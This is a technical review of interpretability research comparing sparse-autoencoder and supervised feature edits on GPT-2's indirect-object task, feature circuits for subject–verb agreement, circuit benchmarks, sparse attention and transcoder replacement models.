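The choice of attributes affects how well this works. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names, but this approximated the activations poorly. Giving each name one feature for first place and another for second place worked about as well as the original scheme, and the resulting features encoded nearly the same thing.

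To change the answer from "Mary" to "Alice", a supervised edit computes

$$a' = a + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Alice}} - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} .$$

Like the SAE edit in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the supervised-feature edit starts from the actual activation and leaves the rest of it unchanged. The main difference is that an SAE feature's strength can vary between prompts, while a supervised feature's strength is fixed.

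Makelov and colleagues edit a group of heads at once because changing a single head often has little effect on the model's answer. The table shows the main groups and what the researchers expected editing each one to do.

| Activations edited | Relevant information | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the name movers and backup name movers | the indirect object's name | a new name directly changes the answer |
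| Queries and keys of the same heads | the repeated name and the order | little change, if the edit alters queries and keys together |
| Values and outputs of the S-Inhibition heads | the repeated name and the order | a smaller logit difference |
| Outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads | the repeated name and the order | a smaller logit difference |

In the May 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues report that, excluding edits to the repeated name, the supervised swaps always agreed with full replacement on more than 80% of prompts. Removing one feature and adding another can therefore match full replacement on most prompts, at least when the experimenter knows which features to use.

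For edits to the repeated name, the unedited model already matched full replacement on most prompts. Wang and colleagues' patches of the S-Inhibition heads suggest a reason. On average, the correct name still scored higher when they changed the repeated name but kept its position, but the wrong name scored higher when they changed only the position.

An edit can have a high agreement rate even if it changes more than its target, so Makelov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify each attribute from the activations of a single location. After a supervised edit, the classifiers detected the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two with high overall accuracy.

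### Testing the reconstructions first

Before editing individual features, Makelov and colleagues checked whether the dictionaries captured the information that the task needs. The sufficiency test replaces the activations in a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{reconstruction}}}{D_{\text{clean}}} .$$

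The necessity test does the opposite. It removes what the dictionary captured, by replacing each activation with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing useful, the logit difference should fall as far as it does under mean ablation:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{error}} - D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{mean}}|} .$$

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.3, mean ablation lowers it to 0.3, and the average plus the error gives 0.9. The necessity score is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

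The sufficiency score can be high even for heads that matter little. If mean ablation of a group lowered the logit difference only from 3.3 to 2.2, a reconstruction with no information about the prompt would still score 0.67. The necessity score doesn't have this problem because it divides by the effect of mean ablation.

The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests, but the SAEs trained on IOI prompts did worse. The May 2024 version calls their approximation significantly worse than the supervised one but not catastrophically bad, whereas the 2025 version calls them good. For most of these SAEs, the reconstructions recovered more than 80% of the logit difference lost to mean ablation. SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, did notably worse than those trained on IOI prompts.

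### The first SAE edits

SAEs that reconstructed activations well did not always produce good edits. In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues edited two, four or six features per activation, using SAEs trained on IOI prompts. These edits could change the order of the names but changed the indirect object only slightly, and they needed more features than the supervised swaps. The SAE features failed to edit the repeated name in the name movers' queries, where the test was more informative than elsewhere. The most successful edits also removed more of the original code than the supervised swaps did, without overwriting it completely.

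One reason could be that the SAEs rarely learned a single feature for each name. Makelov and colleagues suggest that they mostly represent a name with several features, each responding to a small group of names. For name mover 9.9, for example, one feature fires almost only for "Ashley", while another responds to 23 names, including "Elijah", "Emily" and "Keith".

Such a dictionary can reconstruct activations well but is harder to edit. Suppose each feature stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs, so that "Mary" is the sum of a Mary–Anna feature and a Mary–Paul feature. If "John" belongs to two other pairs, replacing "Mary" with "John" means removing two features and adding two. An edit limited to two changes could remove one of the "Mary" features and add one of the "John" features.

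The 2025 version, however, reports only marginal gains from editing more features with this type of SAE, so the spread of names over a few features cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, six changes should do much better than two.

The SAEs trained on web text did even worse, no better than the control SAEs with random feature directions. The 2025 version adds that even 32 changes sometimes failed. Makelov and colleagues trained each web-text SAE on 250 million activations, roughly 35 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, so less training data doesn't explain the weaker result. However, 20% to 90% of the features in each SAE almost never fired, which left fewer to edit.

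### Better SAEs, weeks later

Part of the gap came from how the SAEs were trained and chosen. Makelov (2024) reported in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* that a more thorough search found SAEs whose edits came close to the supervised swaps. These SAEs were also trained on IOI prompts. In every comparison, gated SAEs outperformed "vanilla" SAEs, the standard type with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

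The first study selected SAEs by how few features were active and how much of the logit difference the reconstructions preserved. The follow-up instead selected the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint that brought edited activations closest to the donor's. The greedy search minimises the same distance when it picks features, so this selection favours SAEs that suit the test. The results therefore show what a good SAE can do on IOI, and a typical SAE may do worse.

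The newer SAEs were also trained with a lower learning rate that fell to zero over the last quarter of training, and their unused features were restarted twice. Makelov and colleagues saved each SAE at 14 points during training. They used the same basic schedule for vanilla, gated and TopK SAEs, and the vanilla ones still did worse than the other two, so the type of SAE seems to matter as well as the tuning.

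One likely reason is that the sparsity penalty in a vanilla SAE shrinks coefficients. Swapping two names depends on features that are active in only one of the runs, so the shrinkage doesn't cancel between runs. Gated SAEs should shrink coefficients less because they estimate a feature's strength separately from whether it is active, and TopK SAEs don't use the penalty. None of these studies measures how much of the improvement comes from reduced shrinkage.

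*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), a later workshop paper, compared vanilla, gated and TopK SAEs. Gated and TopK SAEs generally did better than vanilla ones. TopK SAEs almost matched the supervised features, a slightly weaker result than the match claimed in the title.

The version of the original paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, includes these newer SAEs. Its main test allows at most two changes per activation, the same number as a supervised swap. The TopK SAEs in this test keep three features active, which also matches the supervised dictionary. Makelov and colleagues conclude that vanilla SAEs were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. The SAEs came closest when the greedy search could pick any active features, and did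 less well when it had to choose features by their F1 scores. The paper plots the IOI agreement rates but doesn't list them, so it gives no exact figure for the remaining gap.

According to the May 2024 abstract, SAEs were less successful than supervised features at controlling the model, but according to the 2025 abstract, the newer SAE types are competitive. The results for vanilla SAEs and web-text SAEs did not improve in the same way.

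### Patching only the interpretable features

The greedy search can use features that nobody understands. In another experiment on the name movers' outputs, Makelov and colleagues selected every feature that closely matched a simple property of the prompt, as measured by an F1 score above a threshold. They copied the donor's values for these features, kept the recipient's values for the rest, and checked whether the model now gave the donor's name. They also tried the reverse, copying all the other features and checking whether the model kept its original answer.

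Both tests largely succeeded with a threshold of 0.6. The features above the threshold therefore contained most of the information about the answer, and the other features contained little that could change the answer.

With a threshold of 0.8, copying the features above the threshold was much less effective at producing the donor's name. Yet when the researchers kept just these features and copied all the others, the model still gave its original answer. Both tests favored the recipient's answer, probably because the edit covers only the name movers' outputs and the rest of the model is still processing the recipient's prompt. It is therefore easier for a set of features to preserve an answer than to change it, so success at preserving one is weaker evidence.

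### SAGE and public SAEs

Training a separate SAE for every head in a circuit takes a lot of work, and it requires a known circuit. In October 2024, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, adapted the same tests to work without either. On IOI they used two public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each attribute, take 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute, and use gradients to estimate how much patching each connection between two attention heads would change the logit difference.
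2. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects, and separate those that raise the logit difference from those that lower it.
3. Use mean ablation to check which of these connections actually matter, and discard groups with a small effect.
4. Compute supervised features for the outputs of the remaining heads from 10,000 prompts.
5. Edit the head outputs with the supervised features and with up to 16 SAE features, and compare the predictions with those after full replacement.

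The last step needs a way to describe a head's output with features from the residual stream. A head adds its output to the stream, so an SAE that reconstructs the stream well should have features for any important direction the head writes in. Venhoff and colleagues take the features that are active in the stream and keep those whose dot product with the head's output is at least average. They then find the coefficients that best reproduce the output *h*:

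$$c = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top h ,$$

where the columns of *F* are the selected features.

This can lose information even if the SAE itself is good. Suppose the active features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head's output is (0.2, 1.0). The dot products are 0.2 and 0.92, with an average of 0.56, so the method keeps only the second feature and gives it a coefficient of 0.92. The result is about (0.55, 0.74), and the error is 43% as long as the head's output. Using both features could reproduce the output exactly, although one coefficient would be negative.

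The supervised dictionary passed easily, with sufficiency and necessity scores above 0.95 and swaps that succeeded more than 90% of the time in every group of connections. The larger SAE did better than the smaller one on the reconstruction tests, but both did worse than the supervised dictionary.

The SAE edits were much less successful. When Venhoff and colleagues edited the repeated name or the order, even 16 changes did not significantly affect the model's predictions. For the indirect object, the larger SAE improved with more changes in one group of connections but still did worse than the supervised dictionary, while the smaller SAE did not improve.

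SAGE also provides a more informative test of the repeated name. In one of its groups, full replacement of this attribute did change the model's predictions, often to a general word such as "the", so an edit that did nothing would fail. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of heads. Their method picks connections where patching raises the logit difference most, while Makelov and colleagues mainly edited the S-Inhibition heads. An edit can also succeed in this test by breaking the task in the same way as full replacement, without making the model predict another name.

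### Why the results differ

| Date | Study | Training text | What the edit changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | general | residual stream of Pythia-410M | fewer features than principal components |
| May 2024 | Makelov and colleagues | IOI prompts | attention heads of GPT-2 small | two to six changes, below supervised swaps |
| May 2024 | Makelov and colleagues | web text | attention heads of GPT-2 small | often 32 or more changes |
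| June 2024 | Makelov | IOI prompts | attention heads of GPT-2 small | two changes, close to supervised swaps |
| October 2024 | Venhoff and colleagues | general | attention heads of GPT-2 small | 16 changes, failure on two attributes |
| 2025 | Makelov and colleagues | IOI prompts | attention heads of GPT-2 small | two changes, competitive with supervised swaps |

The text an SAE is trained on makes the clearest difference. IOI prompts follow a few fixed templates, so most of the variation an SAE has to explain comes from the two names and their order. A dictionary of about a thousand features can represent these. An SAE trained on web text also has to cover everything else the head does, and Makelov and colleagues found that only some of its features ever fire on IOI prompts.

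But training on IOI prompts also makes the result less impressive. Although the SAE never sees the labels, the experimenter has chosen the task and built prompts in which little varies except the attributes. Someone looking for an unknown mechanism couldn't build such prompts. The close match with supervised swaps shows that an SAE can separate the attributes under favourable conditions, but not that a general-purpose dictionary already contains them as separate features.

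The SAEs in this comparison differ in more than their training text. The web-text SAEs in the GPT-2 experiments were vanilla ones and did not get the later tuning, so better web-text SAEs might do better on the same heads. In a smaller experiment on a different task, Makelov and colleagues used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories and trained TopK SAEs on the same stories instead of on task prompts. Editing two to eight features still did not match the full effect of the supervised features, which suggests that switching to TopK SAEs does not close the gap by itself.

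The measure of success can also make similar edits look better or worse. Cunningham and colleagues used KL divergence, which falls with every step towards the donor's prediction, and compared their edits with edits along another set of directions. The tests on GPT-2 small count only whether the top prediction matches the one from full replacement. An edit that closes 40% of the gap could look efficient on the first measure and fail on the second. The success of general-text dictionaries in 2023 and their failure in 2024 are therefore compatible, even before considering the differences in model and location.

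The attribute matters because SAEs don't represent all attributes equally well. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the indirect object's name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these queries with a wide range of settings. The best SAE had a matching feature (F1 of at least 0.5) for 85% of names when they were the indirect object, but no SAE had a matching feature for more than about 10% of names when they were the repeated name.

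In feature occlusion, an SAE learns features for the indirect object but few for the repeated name. This appears to arise partly because the supervised features for the indirect object are slightly longer on average. Subtracting part of these longer features from the activations before training led the SAEs to learn more features for the repeated name. An edit to the repeated name can therefore fail because the SAE has no separate feature for it, even though the model uses the information.

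Order has only two values, but SAEs trained on the same queries often split it into ten or more features, each of which fires on its own subset of the prompts. These subsets overlap little and have no obvious meaning. Searching separately for each prompt can still work, because only the few features active on that prompt have to change. A fixed set of two features would miss most prompts.

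## How much behaviour do circuits built from features preserve?

The IOI edits changed features in one layer or one group of heads and left the rest of the model running normally. A researcher who proposes a circuit makes the larger claim that a set of parts, spread over many layers, carries out the task. To test this, the researcher keeps those parts and replaces everything else, usually with its average value.

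### Faithfulness and completeness

Let *m* be an output measure such as the logit difference, averaged over prompts. Write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which every part has its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

This measure is a recovered fraction with its zero point at the fully averaged model (the empty circuit) instead of a recipient run. Marks and colleagues compute the averages separately for each token position. Because these are averages over task prompts, the empty circuit retains information that the prompts share, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

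Completeness asks whether the circuit has left anything out. Marks and colleagues measure it as the faithfulness of everything except the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \text{faithfulness}(M \setminus C) .$$

Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, and the ideal is 0. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model and 0.2 in the empty circuit. If the circuit alone gives 1.6, its faithfulness is (1.6 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.5. If the model without the circuit gives 0.48, the completeness score is (0.48 − 0.2)/(3.0 − 0.2) = 0.1.

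The two scores need not add up to 1, because sufficiency and necessity can differ for circuits as they do for single modules. For example, if two features are redundant, a circuit containing only one of them can score 1 on both measures.

### Feature circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M's embeddings and on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector. They treat the model as a graph in which each dictionary feature at each token position is a node, as is each reconstruction error. They keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and select the connections between nodes in a similar way.

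They tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Each pair of prompts differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Structure | Example prompt | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

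The researchers lowered the threshold to get larger circuits and plotted faithfulness on held-out prompts against the number of nodes. Averaged over the four structures, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The version published at ICLR in 2025 adds Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs. In that model, about 500 nodes explained most of the performance, and about 50,000 neurons explained half.

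Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' ability to choose the right verb. It took hundreds of neuron ablations to do the same in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

These figures don't cover the early layers. Nodes there mostly respond to particular words, and the test prompts contain different words from the prompts used to find the circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit, which in Pythia-70M meant measuring faithfulness from layer 2 onwards.

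The comparison also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues count any single entry of a module's output or of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues' circuits of neurons inside the MLP were about as sparse as feature circuits, so the gap between 100 nodes and 1,500 neurons may be due as much to a poor choice of neurons as to the value of a dictionary.

A later study also found sparse structure without training a dictionary. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier neurons and attention outputs determine whether a given MLP neuron fires. They score each earlier component *s* for its relevance to a neuron by

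$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2 \,\text{Var}(\hat{c}_s) ,$$

where *w* contains the neuron's input weights, *u*ₛ is the direction in which the component writes, and *ĉ*ₛ is the component's activation after normalisation. A component scores highly if the neuron reads the direction it writes in and if its activation varies between inputs. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, small sets of high-scoring components preserved a neuron's activation well when all the others had their average values. Doing this for every layer at once left perplexity largely unchanged, provided the sets were not too small. But each neuron has its own set, so the result doesn't imply that a small number of neurons could carry out a whole task.

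### What happens without the reconstruction errors

A more serious problem is that node counts understate how much a feature circuit preserves when it includes error nodes. A feature node is a single number, while an error node is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M. A circuit with 80 features and 20 error nodes therefore has 100 nodes but preserves 10,320 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing error nodes with neurons is unfair, so they repeated the test without error nodes.

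Leaving out the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs did limited damage, but leaving out the residual-stream errors as well severely disrupted the model and capped how faithful a circuit could be, however many features it included. This is probably because the residual stream is the next layer's entire input and the damage recurs at every layer. An additive edit at a single site largely avoids this problem.

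In the completeness test, ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour even when every error node stayed in place, so the errors probably don't hold a second usable copy of the subject's number. They may hold other information that later layers need in order to use the features. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better.

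### Small enough to read

A circuit of several hundred nodes is hard to interpret. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until they had a circuit they could annotate by hand. The Pythia-70M circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma-2-2B circuit has 223, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21.

The finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour is an average over four structures, so it is compatible with an 86-node circuit that explains a fifth of the behaviour. Agreement across a relative clause probably takes more nodes than simple agreement, because the model has to carry information about the subject across several words.

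In both circuits, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. In a second route, features that detect the beginning and end of the relative clause help move the subject's number to the position just before the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of the current noun phrase until the phrase ends. This account of agreement is plausible and quite detailed, but the nodes behind it preserve only 21% of the performance, and some of them are error nodes that nobody can interpret directly.

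Marks and colleagues also automatically generated circuits for thousands of other behaviours in Pythia-70M, such as predicting "to" before an infinitive. They describe evaluating these circuits as an open problem.

### Removing part of a circuit

A circuit that preserves little of the behaviour can still help find features to remove. Marks and colleagues tested this on classifiers that predict from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers relied heavily on gender.

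The researchers found a feature circuit for each classifier, read descriptions of the circuit's features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. They removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on a balanced set of biographies, where a classifier that ignored gender would predict gender correctly 50% of the time.

| Edit | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
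|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| Features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons linked to gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |

Removing the features almost eliminated the classifiers' use of gender. In Gemma-2-2B, it also damaged their ability to recognise the profession, but retraining on the original biased data restored that ability. Removing the same number of neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons and not the features.

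The random features are a weak control because most of them may have been inactive on the biographies. Random features with the same typical strength as the chosen ones would have been a fairer comparison.

### Circuits of whole modules and connections

A circuit can also consist of whole modules or of the connections between them, called edges. Keeping an edge preserves what one module receives from another, so a circuit can include a head's influence on one later head without including its influence on the others.

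*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding such circuits. It includes IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, with GPT-2 small and three newer models. It uses Marks and colleagues' faithfulness formula, but gives parts outside the circuit donor values instead of averages.

A single faithfulness score depends on how large the experimenter allows the circuit to be. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarise the curve in two ways:

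$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

Here *f* is faithfulness and *k* is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well the circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer and reaches a faithfulness of 1.2, the extra 0.2 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD.

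The benchmark compares circuits made of different parts by converting them all to edges. A module counts as all its outgoing edges, and a fraction of its neurons counts as that fraction of its outgoing edges. For example, including 8 of the 768 neurons in a module with 100 outgoing edges counts as including about 1 edge.

The table gives CMD on IOI. Both selection methods use donor values and integrated gradients.

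| Circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Selected nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Selected edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Edge circuits did much better than node circuits. On the easier set of science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, edge circuits scored 0.11 and node circuits 0.67, where lower is better. Part of this gap arises because the size of a node circuit includes every outgoing edge of a module, even if the task uses only one.

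Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, so they could check the selected edges against that circuit. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. The best gradient method scored 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly scored only 0.28, possibly because the researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, but also because testing edges one at a time can miss interactions between them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

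These results don't show whether feature circuits are better than edge circuits, because the benchmark's circuit comparison selects nodes and edges of the original model, not dictionary features. CMD would also be a poor measure of very small circuits, since a low score doesn't imply that a few dozen edges are enough to preserve the behaviour. Sizes from 0.1% to 10% make up only a tenth of the area, so a method that recovered nothing at 5% of the edges but everything from 10% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.07.

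The choice of replacement values matters too. On IOI in GPT-2 small, edges that Mueller and colleagues selected using average values had a CMD of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for edges selected by the same method using donor values. The test also used donor values, which favours edges selected that way. Even so, comparing Marks and colleagues' faithfulness scores directly with the benchmark's would be unwise.

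### Making the model sparser

Another way to get a smaller circuit is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a gate on every possible connection between two tokens in every attention head. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. The training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss near a target:

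$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau .$$

Here *A*ₗ contains the gates of layer *l*, θ is the model's parameters and τ is the target. GPT-2's target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 before the change, and OLMo's was 2.29, compared with 2.25. After the change, GPT-2 used an average of 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44%.

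Draye and colleagues found circuits by ranking components by the effect of patching each one alone, then adding components until the circuit accounted for 90% of the logit difference. They tested GPT-2 on IOI and on predicting a number larger than an earlier one, and OLMo on longer IOI prompts and on completing Python documentation. Circuits in the original models had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges as those in the sparse models. On a prompt where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 in the original model to 9 in the sparse one.

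The reduction is much larger for edges than for heads, presumably because the training penalises connections between tokens. A head that stays in the circuit may still carry several signals, so this method doesn't replace a dictionary when the aim is to edit one signal within a head.

The smaller circuit also describes the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original. Draye and colleagues trained sparse and ordinary versions of a small model from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Both gave the right sums, but the sparse version attended to the digits it needed and to the carry, while the ordinary version spread the information over all the tokens. A nearly unchanged loss after retraining therefore isn't evidence that the original model used the simpler circuit.

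### Replacement models built from transcoders

SAE circuits describe activations, but the MLPs between them still run as before. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activation it receives. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model in which one can trace how features in one layer activate features in the next.

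In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer model. When it replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also build up across layers, because those in early layers alter the input to later ones.

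Narrower tests give much higher figures. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from the paper's memory tasks. Agreement on a single task can therefore be very high even if the same kind of replacement would often fail on general text.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues put the unexplained remainder back. At each layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction:

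$$\text{MLP output} = \text{sum of features} + \text{error} .$$

They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The match is guaranteed by construction, as it is when replacing the full residual stream, so it is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that input, because the errors are specific to it.

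In the resulting graph, error nodes affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to an error stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. Their completeness score, which differs from Marks and colleagues' measure, is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, so higher is better. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error.

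For one example prompt, a graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph for the same prompt with separate transcoders for each layer had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Its longer paths can explain the lower replacement score. If 80% of the inputs at every step come from features, 64% of the influence still comes through features after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths because a single feature can write to many layers.

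Later open transcoders have higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though differences in models and prompts make it hard to say how much of this is progress. The method can also fail on some prompts even when average scores are high. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't identify what triggered the refusal.

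The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them and count the discarded nodes as errors. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, 55 nodes gave 0.70 and 27 nodes gave 0.58.

These scores describe the local replacement model, which may respond to edits differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models and compared the resulting changes in activation. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

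A graph with fixed attention patterns also doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", it only links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". IOI would probably have the same problem. The graph could link "Mary" to the answer but omit the S-Inhibition heads' role in choosing Mary over John.

Sparse attention makes this gap easier to study. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on their original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and identified which attention connections were responsible for each link between features. To account for 90% of a link, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the link from features for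 "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

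## How does a dictionary's sparsity affect how fine an edit can be?

A sparser dictionary uses fewer features to represent each activation, so fewer can differ between the recipient and the donor. Changing two or three of them then covers more of the difference. But a sparser dictionary also reconstructs activations less accurately, so more of the donor's information is left in the reconstruction error, which a feature edit doesn't transfer.

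A simplified formula shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose the recipient's and donor's activations are a distance *D* apart. Part of that difference, of length *E*, lies in the reconstruction errors. The rest is spread evenly over *n* features, which are perpendicular to each other and to the error part. After an edit to *k* of these features, the remaining distance to the donor is

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{(D^2 - E^2)\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) + E^2} .$$

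A sparser dictionary has a smaller *n* and a larger *E*. The table gives the remaining distance for three invented dictionaries, with *D* = 10. Once all *n* features have changed, there is nothing left to edit.

| Dictionary | *n* | *E* | 2 changes | 10 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Sparse | 10 | 4 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Very sparse | 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

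The best sparsity depends on how many changes the experimenter allows, because each dictionary is the best one for some size of edit. Real differences are spread less evenly across features than the formula assumes, so the first few features usually cover more of the difference than it predicts.

### Varying the sparsity coefficient

Both effects appear in the IOI curves of Cunningham and colleagues. The dictionary with a sparsity coefficient of zero had no advantage over principal components. Among the other dictionaries, a larger coefficient meant a higher minimum KL divergence.

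A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty would be no better than principal components. One can build such a dictionary from any set of perpendicular axes by giving each axis two features, one pointing each way. With ReLU coefficients, this dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, and half of its features are active at any time. Because this works equally well for every choice of axes, the training loss does not favor axes that match the properties the model uses.

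When a sparse reconstruction replaced one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which shows that the model was using much of what the dictionary had missed. This rise doesn't predict the minimum KL divergence on IOI, because that was measured on a larger model and with edits that keep the recipient's reconstruction error.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked for a natural level of sparsity. They varied the sparsity coefficient and plotted the average number of active features against the share of variance left unexplained, using the first MLP layer as an example. They consistently found a smooth curve. If activations were built from a fixed set of features, one might expect a bend where adding more active features suddenly stops helping much. They took the smoothness as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features, but said confirming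 this would take many more experiments.

### Does sparsity predict better edits?

The June 2024 follow-up to the IOI study by Makelov and colleagues tested which properties of an SAE predict how well its edits work. For each location in the circuit, it compared 56 versions of an SAE, taken at 14 points during training under each of four sparsity penalties. It ranked these versions by L0 and by how much of the logit difference their reconstructions recovered, then correlated each ranking with the distance between the edited activation and the donor's.

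Dictionaries with a lower L0 had smaller distances. Those that recovered more of the logit difference also tended to have smaller distances, but the relationship was weaker and less regular. This fits the result for the dictionary with no penalty, since a dictionary can preserve the information a task needs without separating it into individually editable features.

The correlations are weaker evidence than 56 versions per location might suggest, because each training run supplied 14 of them. An SAE early in training may be both less sparse and worse in other ways, so some of the correlation could reflect training time. Distance is only a proxy for the effect on the model's output. The follow-up's main test also allowed just two changes per activation, which favours sparse codes for the reason shown in the table.

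### Why three active features are a sharp test

The TopK SAEs in the later IOI tests kept exactly three features active, the same number as the supervised dictionary. With this limit, an SAE can match the supervised dictionary only by using one feature each for the indirect object, the repeated name and the order of the names. If it uses two for the order, it has one left for both names.

The limit on active features also leaves little chance of finding a successful edit by luck. With three features active in each of the two runs, there are at most six candidates and 15 possible pairs. With 25 active in each run, there can be 50 candidates and 1,225 pairs. Editing some of those pairs might bring the result close to the donor even if the features have no clear connection to the attribute.

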